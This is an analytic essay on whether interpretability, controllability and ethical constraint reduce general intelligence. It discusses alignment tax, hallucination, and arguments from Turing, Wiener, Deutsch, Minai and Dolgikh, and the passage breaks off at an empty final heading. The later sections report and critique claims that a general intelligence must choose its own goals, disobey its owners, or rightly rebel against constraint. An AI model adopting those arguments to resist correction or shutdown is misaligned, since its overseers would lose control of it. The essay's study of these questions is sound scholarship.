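# Whether interpretability and controllability trade off against general intelligence

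## The four properties and what a trade-off with intelligence means

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a single system can combine general intelligence, roughly the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks, including new ones, with robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethical constraint. Some claim that no system can, and that a machine people can fully understand, reliably direct and hold to moral rules will always be less capable. Others see no conflict in principle and attribute the losses observed so far to particular techniques. The dispute is part of the study of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment* frames it as a question of whether robust alignment is compatible with the mental capacities that general intelligence needs.

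If the claim is true, a developer must choose between ability and oversight. A company that chose oversight would sell a weaker product than a rival that did not, and a regulator who required oversight would make everyone's products weaker. Even if the claim is false, it matters how much a safety technique reduces a model's general capabilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that developers are more likely to adopt a technique that is simple to add and reduces those capabilities only a little.

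### Robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethical constraint

*AI Alignment*, a survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), groups the four properties under the acronym RICE, for robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. It treats them as intermediate objectives that serve alignment. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, provide an example of each.

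Robustness means behaving as intended when inputs are unusual or chosen by an adversary. The standard test for a language model is the jailbreak, a prompt worded to elicit what the model would normally refuse. A robust model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent also refuses when the request is framed as a scene in a play. Ji and colleagues stress that robustness concerns a system's objective as well as its skill. A jailbroken model that writes excellent instructions is still competent, but it isn't behaving as intended.

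Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why a system produces its outputs. If a model advises a bank to refuse a loan, for example, it is interpretable to the extent that a reviewer can establish whether the applicant's income or her postcode drove the advice. The model's own explanation can settle this only if it is truthful, so Ji and colleagues want both honest systems and tools that examine the concepts and mechanisms inside the network.

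Controllability is the degree to which people can direct, correct or stop a system. For example, an agent (a language model with tools for acting on a computer) might be halfway through reorganising a company's files when its operator tells it to stop. A controllable agent stops and accepts different instructions. Ji and colleagues treat controllability as including corrigibility, which is an agent's disposition to let its overseers correct it or shut it down.

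An ethical constraint is a limit that moral norms set on a system's conduct. One of the survey's examples of a violation is bias against particular groups. A model that ranks job applicants would respect the norm against such bias if it gave the same rank to two CVs that differed only in the applicant's name. Developers can train such a limit into the model or enforce it from outside with a filter that blocks certain outputs.

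A model can have one of these properties without the others. A perfectly obedient model will help its operator commit fraud, and a model whose every step is open to inspection may still fall to a jailbreak. Evidence that one of the four reduces ability is therefore not evidence about the rest. Ethical conduct may even depend on ability. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024) argue in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* that a system can recognise a threat to human values only if it understands those values, can reason about people's intentions and can predict the effects of actions. When they put scenarios to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, the chatbots explained human dignity well if the question mentioned it, but nearly always overlooked it when it was only implicit in the scenario. Those chatbots date from 2023 and 2024, but the argument that reliable ethical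 conduct requires these abilities does not depend on their results.

### Two definitions of general intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and drew from them a single sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then gave the sentence a mathematical form. The agent, π, sends actions to an environment, μ, and receives observations and a reward, a number that indicates how good its situation is. Its value in that environment, V(π, μ), is the total reward it can expect there, which the definition caps at 1. Its intelligence is a weighted sum over all the environments that a computer could simulate:

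Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment μ, so simple environments count for more. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that nobody can use the formula directly to score a real agent.

This dispute depends on where an agent's goal comes from. Legg and Hutter decided against building the goal into the agent, since each agent would then have only one. In their framework, the reward signal defines the goal from outside, much as an animal trainer does with treats, and the task can be "a puzzle of our choosing". This is compatible with people setting the goals. A constraint can still lower an agent's score to some degree, because some computable environments reward exactly what the constraint forbids, and an agent that refuses gives up that reward.

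Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, starts from animals instead. He defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment productively and creatively in almost every situation it meets, including very novel ones, and to do so "on its own behalf" rather than to perform tasks for users. This makes autonomy part of the definition, so a system that did every human job superbly, but only on instruction, would not qualify. Minai concludes that near-total human control of such agents is impossible even in principle. He also argues for this from the demands of acting in an unpredictable world, but much of the conclusion already follows from his definition.

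A definition can also rule out a trade-off without any evidence. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, describe a common usage in which a system is misaligned insofar as its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. Alignment in that sense cannot reduce ability, because it is defined as ability. They also quote two laboratories' definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Google DeepMind defines "competent AGI" as matching the 50th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and does not mention whose goals it serves. In OpenAI's charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work with economic value, where "autonomous" could mean either working without step-by-step guidance or choosing one's own ends. A system that is autonomous only in the first sense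 can still be told to stop, like a contractor who works unsupervised, but one that chooses its own ends may not agree to stop.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths called weights. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts these weights to reduce the network's mistakes, so no programmer writes the rules by which the model answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides this training process into stages.

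In pretraining, developers train the network to predict what comes next in a huge amount of text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model uses that knowledge. Developers may train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers can reward correctness directly when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding. This training has helped to produce reasoning systems, which work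 through a problem by writing out a chain of thought before they answer.

Because the weights come from this process rather than a design, building a model does not tell people how it works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still lists models' inner workings among the things researchers poorly understand. Post-training does not automatically make them clearer. In a table matching methods to objectives, Ji and colleagues credit RLHF mainly with controllability and ethicality, secondarily with robustness, and not at all with interpretability.

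Dividing training into stages also lets researchers test a model before and after safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the first score minus the second, which measures the size of a loss but not its cause.

### Four meanings of "trade-off"

Suppose a laboratory trains two models on the same budget and scores each out of 100 for ability and for readability, meaning how easily people can follow why the model gives its answers. Model A gets 80 for ability and 40 for readability. Model B, which the laboratory trained with readability in mind, gets 72 and 70. We might naturally say that the laboratory traded eight points of ability for readability, but that sentence could express any of four claims.

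Strict incompatibility is the claim that no possible system can have both properties in full, meaning a score of 100 on each. The two models are not evidence for this, since neither comes close to 100 on both. The claim could also be true but matter very little, if a system could score 99 on both.

The frontier is the set of best combinations of properties that any method could achieve at a given budget. A frontier trade-off is the amount of one property that must be given up to gain more of another along the frontier. If A and B were both on the frontier, no method could produce a model with B's readability and A's ability for the same money.

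A method loss comes from the technique now in use, and a better technique could remove it. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how InstructGPT, an early model shaped by human feedback, got worse at some public language tests when OpenAI trained it, and how OpenAI reduced this loss by mixing pretraining text back into the feedback stage.

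Withheld capability is an ability that a system still has but is trained or configured not to use. Model B might be able to answer the questions it lost marks on but decline to because it cannot explain its answers. Relaxing the rule that requires explanations would then restore the eight points. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews evidence, limited to selected models, that some post-training changes a model's refusals more readily than its underlying knowledge, but it cautions against concluding that such training never changes the knowledge.

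A single measured gap can mix several of these, and the literature does not always distinguish them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as safety fine-tuning "inevitably" sacrificing general performance. Under this definition, a measured loss counts as necessary before anyone has looked for a method that avoids it.

Suppose the laboratory invents a new training method and produces Model C, which scores 85 for ability and 75 for readability. C beats both earlier models on both scores. A readability of 70 therefore did not require an ability as low as 72, so the frontier did not force B's eight-point loss. Readability may still limit ability at the frontier, where the best possible models at that budget might score 95 for ability and 50 for readability, or 88 and 80. C sits inside that frontier, and while methods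 are improving towards it, both scores can rise together. Once they reach it, choosing a readability of 80 instead of 50 lowers ability by seven points. A larger budget can also move the whole frontier outward, making a new model better on both scores without changing how steeply the frontier slopes.

Showing that the frontier is flat means showing that the most readable systems can be as capable as any others. Trial and error is a poor way to do that when a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. The alternative is to calculate the frontier, which a team at Apple has done for one narrow version of the problem.

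In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) ask how much training can increase reward for a given amount of drift from the base model, with the base model and reward model held fixed. They measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ more. The usual training objective is to maximise expected reward minus λ times the drift, where λ sets how heavily drift is penalised. Its exact solution multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one, so the ideal aligned model is the base model with its higher-reward answers made more likely. The gain in reward then equals λ times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions, and the team can estimate the whole frontier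 between reward and drift from samples of the base model before any training.

They compared three existing methods with this frontier on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-N, which draws N answers and returns the one with the highest reward, came close to it. The reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and GRPO fell well short, so much of their drift comes from the algorithms themselves and is not needed to reach the same reward. But even an ideal method needs more drift to get more reward, and best-of-N gets near the frontier only by generating many answers to each question. It is less clear how far this bears on intelligence, because drift is only a rough proxy for lost ability. A model could change its tone a great deal and forget nothing. A different base model would also have a different frontier.

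Without such a calculation, researchers can only draw a line through the best results they have, and that line describes only the method that produced them. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) trained the model Qwen in two ways to place less weight on power as a value, and plotted the checkpoints' gains on that target against system-level side effects. The checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning formed one frontier. Those from direct preference optimisation, which learns from preferences without a separate reward model, formed another, and neither frontier shows the limit for other methods.

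### The main positions

Some people who think general intelligence is incompatible with full oversight argue from the premise that new knowledge requires conjecture and the criticism of errors, which *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) sets out. Others argue from Minai's premise that a general intelligence acts for itself, or from limits like those Yampolskiy (2022) gathers from several fields in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Their opponents answer that designers choose which machine to build. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell in support of this answer. He says "we would be toast" if the task were to take a highly intelligent machine as given and work out how to control it, but fortunately it is not.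 Many engineers take no side on the principle and treat each loss as a limitation of the method used until someone shows otherwise.

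## The view that insight requires error

### Turing's case for fallible machines

Alan Turing gave an early version of the argument that a perfectly reliable machine cannot be intelligent in a February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was designing. Towards the end of the lecture, he concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (*Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*, typescript *AMT/B/1* in the Turing Digital Archive).

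Turing was replying to an objection based on limits of mechanical reasoning that he, Kurt Gödel and other logicians had proved in the 1930s. One result is that, for certain systems of logic, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine that never errs at this job must sometimes give no answer. According to the objection, a human mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought eventually to decide any formula, so people can do something that no machine can.

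Turing thought this comparison unfair. Mathematicians blunder when they try out new methods, and their colleagues forgive them and give them another chance, but would probably not do the same for a machine. "Fair play" meant letting the machine occasionally give a wrong answer where it would otherwise give none. The theorems restrict only machines that never err, so, as Turing pointed out, they set no limit on how intelligent a fallible machine might be.

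Turing had already made this point in his 1946 design report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* quotes him as writing that a machine could show intelligence, and probably play very good chess, at the risk of occasional serious mistakes. The dispute continues. The logician Martin Davis endorses Turing's reply, while the physicist Roger Penrose, who believes that mathematical truths exist independently of mathematicians, argues that human mistakes do not matter here.

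The theorems allow for a machine that is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer. For example, a program can generate every possible proof in turn, check each one, and report that a formula is provable when it finds a proof. Its reports are always correct, but for some formulas it searches forever. Turing's sentence therefore holds if an infallible machine must answer every question, but not if it may abstain (answer "I don't know" instead of guessing). How intelligent an abstaining machine can be depends on how often it must abstain, which the theorems do not determine.

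Turing also expected mistakes from machines that learn. In the lecture he observed that computers had so far been given only jobs planned in such detail that the user understood what was going on throughout. He imagined a machine that could rewrite its own instructions until nobody would recognise them and yet do the original job better, like a pupil who adds to what his master taught him. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it, although he may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Intelligent behaviour, he wrote, presumably consists in "a departure from the completely disciplined behaviour involved in computation", though a slight one that does not lead to randomness or pointless loops. He added that learned processes cannot be completely certain to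 give the right result, because then nobody could unlearn them.

The same paper distinguishes errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. An error of functioning is a fault that stops a machine from behaving as designed. An error of conclusion is a false output from a machine that is working properly, for example one that generalises from past cases and then meets an exception. Turing's argument requires only errors of conclusion, and it gives no reason why an intelligent machine would ignore an instruction to stop. Even if he is right, then, the machine would be less accurate and harder for its user to understand, but it may still be controllable.

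### The argument from conjecture

A broader argument, about where new ideas come from, derives from the philosopher Karl Popper. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) applies it to AI and also draws on the physicist David Deutsch.

This view starts from the observation that an explanation goes beyond the evidence for it. Suppose records show that storms tend to follow a falling barometer. The falling barometer might cause the storms, or a drop in air pressure might cause both, and the records fit both explanations equally well. Someone could test them by pushing the needle down by hand and seeing whether a storm follows, but the records do not contain this experiment, and nobody would think of it without first suspecting that the needle is only a sign. People therefore have to guess the right explanation because they cannot deduce it from the records. Since many incompatible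 explanations can fit the same records, most guesses will be wrong, and people find out which by testing and criticising them. A mind that could never hold a false idea, even briefly, could therefore never hold a new explanation, because it could not know in advance whether that explanation was false.

A statistician might object that evidence can lead gradually to the true explanation by raising its probability. Thomas answers with an argument that Popper and David Miller published in 1983. They claimed that evidence eliminates hypotheses that conflict with it but does not support what the remaining hypotheses claim beyond it. For example, learning that a die has landed on an even number raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3, but only because it eliminates the odd numbers. It gives no reason to prefer six to two or four. Many statisticians reply that comparing hypotheses is all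 they need. Thomas accepts that the probability calculus is useful for this, but insists that someone must first propose the right hypothesis.

Thomas builds this view into the definitions. Intelligence is how efficiently a system creates explanatory knowledge, so a model that has absorbed all of physics from its training text may be highly competent but not very intelligent. A general intelligence must also be able to extend the range of hypotheses it can consider, because a system cannot discover errors it cannot express. For example, a system that can represent only correlations cannot learn from any number of weather records that the barometer does not cause the storms.

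According to Thomas, today's language models do not meet this requirement. Training adjusts a network's weights but does not change the set of functions the network can represent. After training, mistakes normally do not change the weights either. When a conversation with a chatbot seems to produce a new idea, Thomas credits the person, who asks pointed questions, spots the failures and keeps the answers that work.

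The claim about the network is weak. A language model can write hypotheses in words or code, including ones that nobody has stated before, so a fixed network does not imply a fixed set of explanations. The claim about conversations is more plausible, but for some problems a program can replace the person in rejecting the failures and keeping the successes.

Mathematics has clear cases of people learning from false ideas. In *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience*, an essay on what automated proof might do to mathematics, DeDeo (2023) quotes a mathematician who sometimes assumes that an object exists while suspecting that its definition is wrong. The mathematician does the interesting part of the proof with the faulty object, then repairs the definition. The correct definition could not have come first, because only the flawed attempt showed what the proof required of the object.

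DeDeo explains the value of such episodes in terms of mental models, the simplified pictures people use to predict how something will behave. People correct these models when a prediction fails, and pay more attention to whatever surprised them. A mathematician who never made a false prediction would have no reason to correct their model. DeDeo therefore worries about proof assistants such as Lean, programs that check each step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean rejects an unjustified step as soon as the user enters it, whereas a mathematician working on paper can write nonsense and leave it there while developing the idea.

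He does not expect the loss to be complete, because mathematicians can still be wrong about what a prover will do. Lean is also more permissive than this account suggests, because its keyword "sorry" can stand in for a missing proof. A user can state a false lemma, write "sorry" in place of its proof, and build on it for weeks, while Lean warns only that the work is incomplete.

### Errors in the search and errors in the answer

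These arguments show that a mind must be free to consider ideas that turn out to be false, but not that it must pass them on. Dividing a system into two parts helps make this distinction precise. A generator proposes candidates, many of them wrong, and a checker accepts or rejects them.

Turing described such systems. In *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), he suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of search, and that the crudest method is to test the whole numbers in order for the required property. One such puzzle in his 1950 paper is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A machine that starts at 51 makes thirty wrong guesses before it reaches 81 (8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81), but someone who sees only the answer doesn't see those errors.

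Suppose a generator's guesses are independent and 1 in 100 is right. The probability that 300 guesses are all wrong is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so about 95% of the time the batch contains at least one right answer. If the checker is perfect, the system releases only right answers. But it needs the computing time for 300 guesses, and in the other 5% of cases it gives no answer.

Now suppose that the checker accepts every right guess but also 1% of the wrong ones. On average, a batch contains 3 right guesses and 297 wrong ones, and the checker accepts about 3 of the wrong ones, so about half of the accepted answers are wrong even though the checker judges at least 99% of guesses correctly. More guessing does not change this share, since 3,000 guesses would yield about 30 right answers and 30 wrong ones. To reduce the share of wrong answers to 1%, the checker must accept only about 1 wrong guess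 in 10,000. Adding a second check with the same 1% failure rate would achieve this if the two checks failed independently, but a model that checks its own work may well miss the same mistake twice. Harder problems also need better checkers. If only 1 guess in 10,000 is right, the original checker accepts about 100 wrong answers for every right one.

A system with a good enough checker can be inventive without releasing errors, so the argument from error does not establish strict incompatibility. It does support a warning about safety methods that act on the generator. Suppose a method made a model avoid anything that looked unlikely, and its proportion of right guesses on hard problems fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The chance that 300 guesses included a right one would fall from 95% to 26%, and no checker could recover answers the model had not generated. Training on human feedback might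 have a similar effect, since it can reduce the variety of a model's outputs.

Some errors have been useful even after publication. In 1924 Solomon Lefschetz published a proof of what mathematicians now call the hard Lefschetz theorem. DeDeo notes that the proof was incorrect but productive enough to found a field. A strict checker would have rejected the proof, but other mathematicians could have used the idea just as well if Lefschetz had presented it as a conjecture with an incomplete argument. Turing wrote in 1950 that conjectures suggest useful lines of research and do no harm provided that the author makes clear which statements are proved and which are guesses.

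### Mathematics, and problems without a checker

Mathematics comes closest to having a perfect checker. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean. The Next Web (2026), in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, reported OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Lean verifies the steps of the formalised results, so the model's false starts and general unreliability do not matter for those. The rest need human referees, who work slowly and sometimes miss mistakes. As in the worked example above, the share of wrong results that survive refereeing depends on how many were wrong to begin with as well as on how carefully the referees read.

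Even when Lean accepts a proof, people still need to check the definitions it uses. DeDeo recounts a talk by Johan Commelin about a project to formalise a theorem of Peter Scholze's, which states that certain mathematical objects called Ext groups are zero. If the team had simply defined all Ext groups as zero, through malice or carelessness, Lean would have accepted the proof, but it would have been worthless. The team therefore supplied tests so that others could confirm that the defined objects behaved as they should.

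Mathematicians also use definitions to introduce new concepts, and no program can verify that a concept is worth having. According to DeDeo, mathematicians learn how important a result is by getting stuck on a problem and finding that the result gets them past it. Software could instead measure how central a theorem is in the network of dependencies between proofs. But such a score is only a proxy for the mathematicians' judgement, and DeDeo imagines a "zombie mathematics" in which people celebrate theorems for their scores. A question generator paired with a checker that ranked its output this way might produce a large number of true but pointless results.

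Outside mathematics, the only way to test an idea is often to act on it. A chemist who tries a compound that does not work may lose a week. An agent that manages a company's servers might have to change a setting to find out whether it matters, and if the guess is wrong, the servers go down. Developers can often keep wrong guesses from doing harm by giving the agent a copy of the system to experiment on. Where no adequate copy exists, the agent must take risks or learn more slowly. This looks like a frontier trade-off, because better simulations can reduce it but there will still be things that nobody knows how to simulate.

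When nobody can yet test an idea, even by acting on it, a system can still follow Turing's advice and label the idea as a guess. To do that, the system needs a reasonable estimate of how likely the idea is to be right.

### Hallucination and creativity

Language models often hallucinate, which means they produce false statements as fluently as true ones, without marking them as guesses. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) give proofs that no language model can be right about everything. They also claim that the mechanisms behind creative generation necessarily increase the risk of hallucination.

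Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how often a model chooses less probable words. If a model gives two possible next words probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, 0.5 makes them 94% and 6%, and 2 makes them 67% and 33%. Answers at low temperatures are accurate but repetitive, and raising the temperature makes them more varied but more often wrong. A system that releases its only attempt therefore has to trade accuracy against variety. But a system that makes many attempts at a high temperature and then checks them can have the variety without releasing the errors, so "necessarily" is too strong.

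Mohsin and colleagues also blame the way developers test models, since many benchmarks give an admission of uncertainty the same mark as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) develop this explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, where they compare a model to a student in an exam that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so the student should always guess. Developers who train models to do well on such tests teach them to guess too. If a wrong answer lost the student one point, guessing would raise the expected score only above 50% confidence, and a penalty of nine points would raise that threshold to 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state such a threshold in their instructions.

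Kalai and colleagues also trace some errors to pretraining. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that saw it only once in training has little evidence of the date, but a model trained to imitate text will still tend to produce a plausible one. A model can avoid such errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of known answers with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else, though Turing would probably not have called that machine intelligent. Their argument suggests that much confident error is a method loss, caused by how developers score answers, but it leaves open how useful a model would be if it abstained whenever it should.

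Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested whether techniques for reducing hallucination make models less creative. They expected that the techniques would. They tried three:

- Chain of verification makes the model draft an answer, write questions that would test the draft, answer them and revise.
- Decoding by contrasting layers (DoLa) changes how the model picks each word. It takes the scores that a late layer of the network gives to the possible next words and subtracts the scores from an earlier layer, which favours words that gain support as the computation proceeds.
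- Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents and adds the closest matches to the prompt.

The team applied these techniques to models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. One of their two tests, NeoCoder, consists of 199 programming problems with up to five restrictions on the techniques a solution may use. It measures divergent creativity, the ability to produce different ideas, by the share of techniques in a model's program that appear in none of about 30 human solutions. It measures convergent creativity by the share of programs that work and obey the restrictions. In the other test, CS4, models write stories that must satisfy up to 39 constraints, and divergent creativity is measured by how rarely a story repeats sequences of words. The table gives the change in divergent creativity relative to the same model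 without the technique.

| Technique | NeoCoder | CS4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of verification | Up to about +12.5% for LLaMA 1B; +2% to +4% for LLaMA 8B and Qwen 7B; −3% to +2% for Mistral 7B | +5% to +8% for LLaMA 1B and 8B; about +2% for Mistral 7B |
| DoLa | Mostly −2.5% to −0.5% | About −8% for LLaMA 1B; −3% to −2% for LLaMA 8B and Mistral 7B |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3%, with no clear direction | Not tested |

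Convergent creativity hardly changed under any of the three methods. The contrast between verification and DoLa fits the division between checkers and generators. Verification examines a draft the model has already written and prompts the model to look for alternatives, while DoLa alters the probabilities before there is a draft to examine. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that DoLa reduces divergent creativity by subtracting the early layers, whose activity predicted creative output better than that of later layers. When they strengthened the five layers most associated with creativity and weakened the five least associated with it, divergent creativity rose and convergent creativity did not fall.

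The effects are small, and these models are much weaker than today's leading ones. The team did not isolate what makes verification work, and they suggest that retrieval had little effect because it found poorly matched documents. Neither test counts false statements, so the results do not show how each technique's effect on creativity compares with its effect on accuracy. NeoCoder's divergent score also counts unusual techniques in programs that fail, so it measures how varied the guesses are, not how many are good. Still, verification raised the divergent scores in most of the models. If removing errors always removed ideas, it should have lowered them, assuming that it removed errors here as it had in earlier work.

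## The view that general intelligence must choose its own goals

### Wiener's clever slave

The argument from error doesn't explain why an intelligent machine would disobey its owner. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), looked for an explanation in the history of slavery. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel. A master wants a slave who is subservient but intelligent enough to help him, yet "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener supposed that clever Greek philosophers must often have directed the duller Romans who owned them.

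That passage offers only the analogy. Wiener's reasons, given in the rest of the article, concern speed and understanding. He describes checkers programs that learned by adjusting the weight they gave to various features of a position so that the weights fitted their record of wins and losses. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such a program could beat its programmer, who no longer had a working understanding of how it reached its moves. Machines also act faster than people can follow. Wiener imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could stop it but goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have done so six months earlier.

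Neither machine chooses its own goal. The checkers program always tries to win, and the factory always makes bottles. Better monitoring would therefore help, and Wiener wanted people's understanding of their machines to keep pace with the machines' performance. He expected the danger to grow as machines improved, but he claimed only that "complete" intelligence and "complete" subservience are incompatible. He did not estimate how much each gain in intelligence would reduce obedience.

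### Deutsch's disobedient program

The physicist David Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, an essay from 2019, locates the conflict in the goals themselves. His argument has five steps:

1. Thinking creates explanations, by guessing and then criticising the guesses.
2. Objectives are ideas too. People form them while they think, and revise them as they revise any other idea.
3. There is no test that picks out true ideas, or even probably true ones, in advance, so nobody can say beforehand which ideas a thinker will need.
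4. A program that thinks must therefore have the whole space of ideas open to it, including ideas about what to aim for, and must choose among them by its own criteria.
5. It follows that nobody can know in advance what the program will never think, and that nobody can create it by training it to meet a fixed objective.

Deutsch gave an example of the second step in a podcast interview, Sana's *David Deutsch*. Someone adding 357 to 753 in her head knows exactly what would count as success, whereas a gardener figures out what the garden should be while working on it.

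Deutsch uses chess programs to show what he thinks is missing from today's AI. Since Turing's first design in 1948, programmers have improved them by confining the search ever more narrowly to moves that are likely to win. A general intelligence could also learn to win, but it might decide halfway through to play the most interesting move instead, or invent a new game. Deutsch calls every program written so far a TOM, an old joke acronym for "Totally Obedient Moron". He thinks researchers who want general intelligence should aim for the opposite, a DATA, or "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application". Rewarding disobedience would not produce one, because a program that disobeyed for the reward would be doing as it was told.

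Deutsch also has a moral objection to constraint. He holds that anything that can think is a person. Giving Siri humiliating tasks harms nobody, but building a general intelligence that was compelled to play chess would be as wrong as raising a child to be unable to choose her own path. Such a person would be entitled to rebel. This objection doesn't depend on the claim about ability, since building an obedient general intelligence could still be wrong even if it were possible.

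Deutsch cites prehistory as evidence that constraint damages thought. Early humans were creative enough to learn language and make fires, yet they invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years. He blames cultures that trained children to be psychologically unable to depart from tradition. Other explanations are possible, such as small populations, which Deutsch considers less important. But even if he is right about the cause, the example is weak evidence of how a rule against a few harmful acts would affect thought, because those cultures suppressed nearly all new behaviour, while such a rule permits most of it.

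### Minai's safe agents and useful agents

Minai starts from what people want a general intelligence to do for them. He lists the attributes of a safe agent, including obedience, honesty, reliability and transparency. He then lists thirteen attributes of a useful agent, including autonomy, creativity, lifelong learning and the ability to revise plans in real time. He argues that even a robot waiter would need all thirteen, because no set of instructions covers everything that can happen in a restaurant. Without these attributes, the robot would keep making bad choices or asking for help.

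The same attributes would enable the robot to deceive, disobey and do harm. Years of learning could also weaken the good behaviour it was built with, or the robot could deliberately discard it. Minai concludes that designers must give up some safety to get a useful agent, and that they can achieve "bounded alignment" at best. He names this after bounded rationality, the idea that real decision-makers settle for options that are good enough. An agent meets his standard if almost everyone it affects finds its behaviour acceptable almost all the time, which is about what people already expect from well-behaved humans and trained animals.

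The first half of this argument moves too quickly from what an agent can do to what it will do. A surgeon's skill would let her kill a patient, but hospitals look for surgeons who will use their skill well rather than hiring less skilful ones. Minai shows that a capable agent would be able to disobey, but such an agent could still be strongly disposed to obey.

His point about lifelong learning is stronger, because it concerns the disposition. A robot that changes itself every night may have different goals on Friday than it had on Monday. Its makers could let it learn in batches and test each new version before release, but then it would adapt more slowly. This looks like a frontier trade-off whose size depends on how quickly the robot's surroundings change and how long the tests take.

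Minai would teach agents ethics in stages from the start of training, as parents teach children, and might build in unchangeable features that limit misbehaviour without reducing performance too much. He wants the values to go so deep that the agent would find violating them "mentally intolerable". This closely resembles the upbringing that Deutsch blames for prehistoric stagnation. Both think full control of a general intelligence is a mistaken aim, but they disagree about whether to give it values that it cannot abandon.

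### Dolgikh's argument from evolution

Serge Dolgikh, a computer scientist in Kyiv, tries to derive the conflict from how a general intelligence would develop. Dolgikh (2024), in *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence*, considers a system that tries out variations and keeps those that succeed in its environment. Let V be the set of variations it is free to try, V_R the smaller set that remains after people impose constraints, and Ω a measure of success. Then

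max Ω over V ≥ max Ω over V_R

because every variation in the smaller set is also in the larger one. Dolgikh infers that freely evolving systems become better adapted than constrained ones.

The inequality is correct, but its two sides are equal when the most successful variation breaks no rules. It also compares the best variations that exist, while a real system finds only some of them. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 variations are good and the system has time to test 50 at random. It will find at least one good variation about 40% of the time. If a rule excludes 800 variations, including one of the good ones, nine of the remaining 200 are good and the chance rises to about 93%. Chess programmers narrow the search for this reason. Safety rules have a different purpose, and a badly drafted one might exclude all ten good variations, so whether a constraint helps depends on what it excludes.

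Dolgikh's remaining steps concern goals. Forming an intention helps a system plan, as picking a destination helps a traveller plan a route, so evolution should favour systems that form intentions and should keep modifying those intentions. A general aim, such as survival, sits above them. An aim that specified what to eat and when would rule out useful alternatives, while one as vague as "attain maximum goodness" would give no guidance. Dolgikh suggests that the system would have to keep reinterpreting its aim to suit its circumstances. Its objectives could then drift away from human ones, possibly quickly, because software can change much faster than a biological species.

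But reinterpreting an aim is different from replacing it. An employee told to improve customer service must decide what that means in practice, and she can ask her manager whether she has understood. Dolgikh leaves a fuller treatment of reinterpretation to later work. His preprint *The General Constraining Arguments of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) concludes that an intelligence beyond reliable control "cannot be excluded". *General intelligence and the limits of assured alignment*, a summary of his journal article from the same year, goes further and presents divergence from human norms as "a logical consequence" of open-ended intelligence. The 2024 argument supports only the first, weaker conclusion.

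### Relying on rival systems

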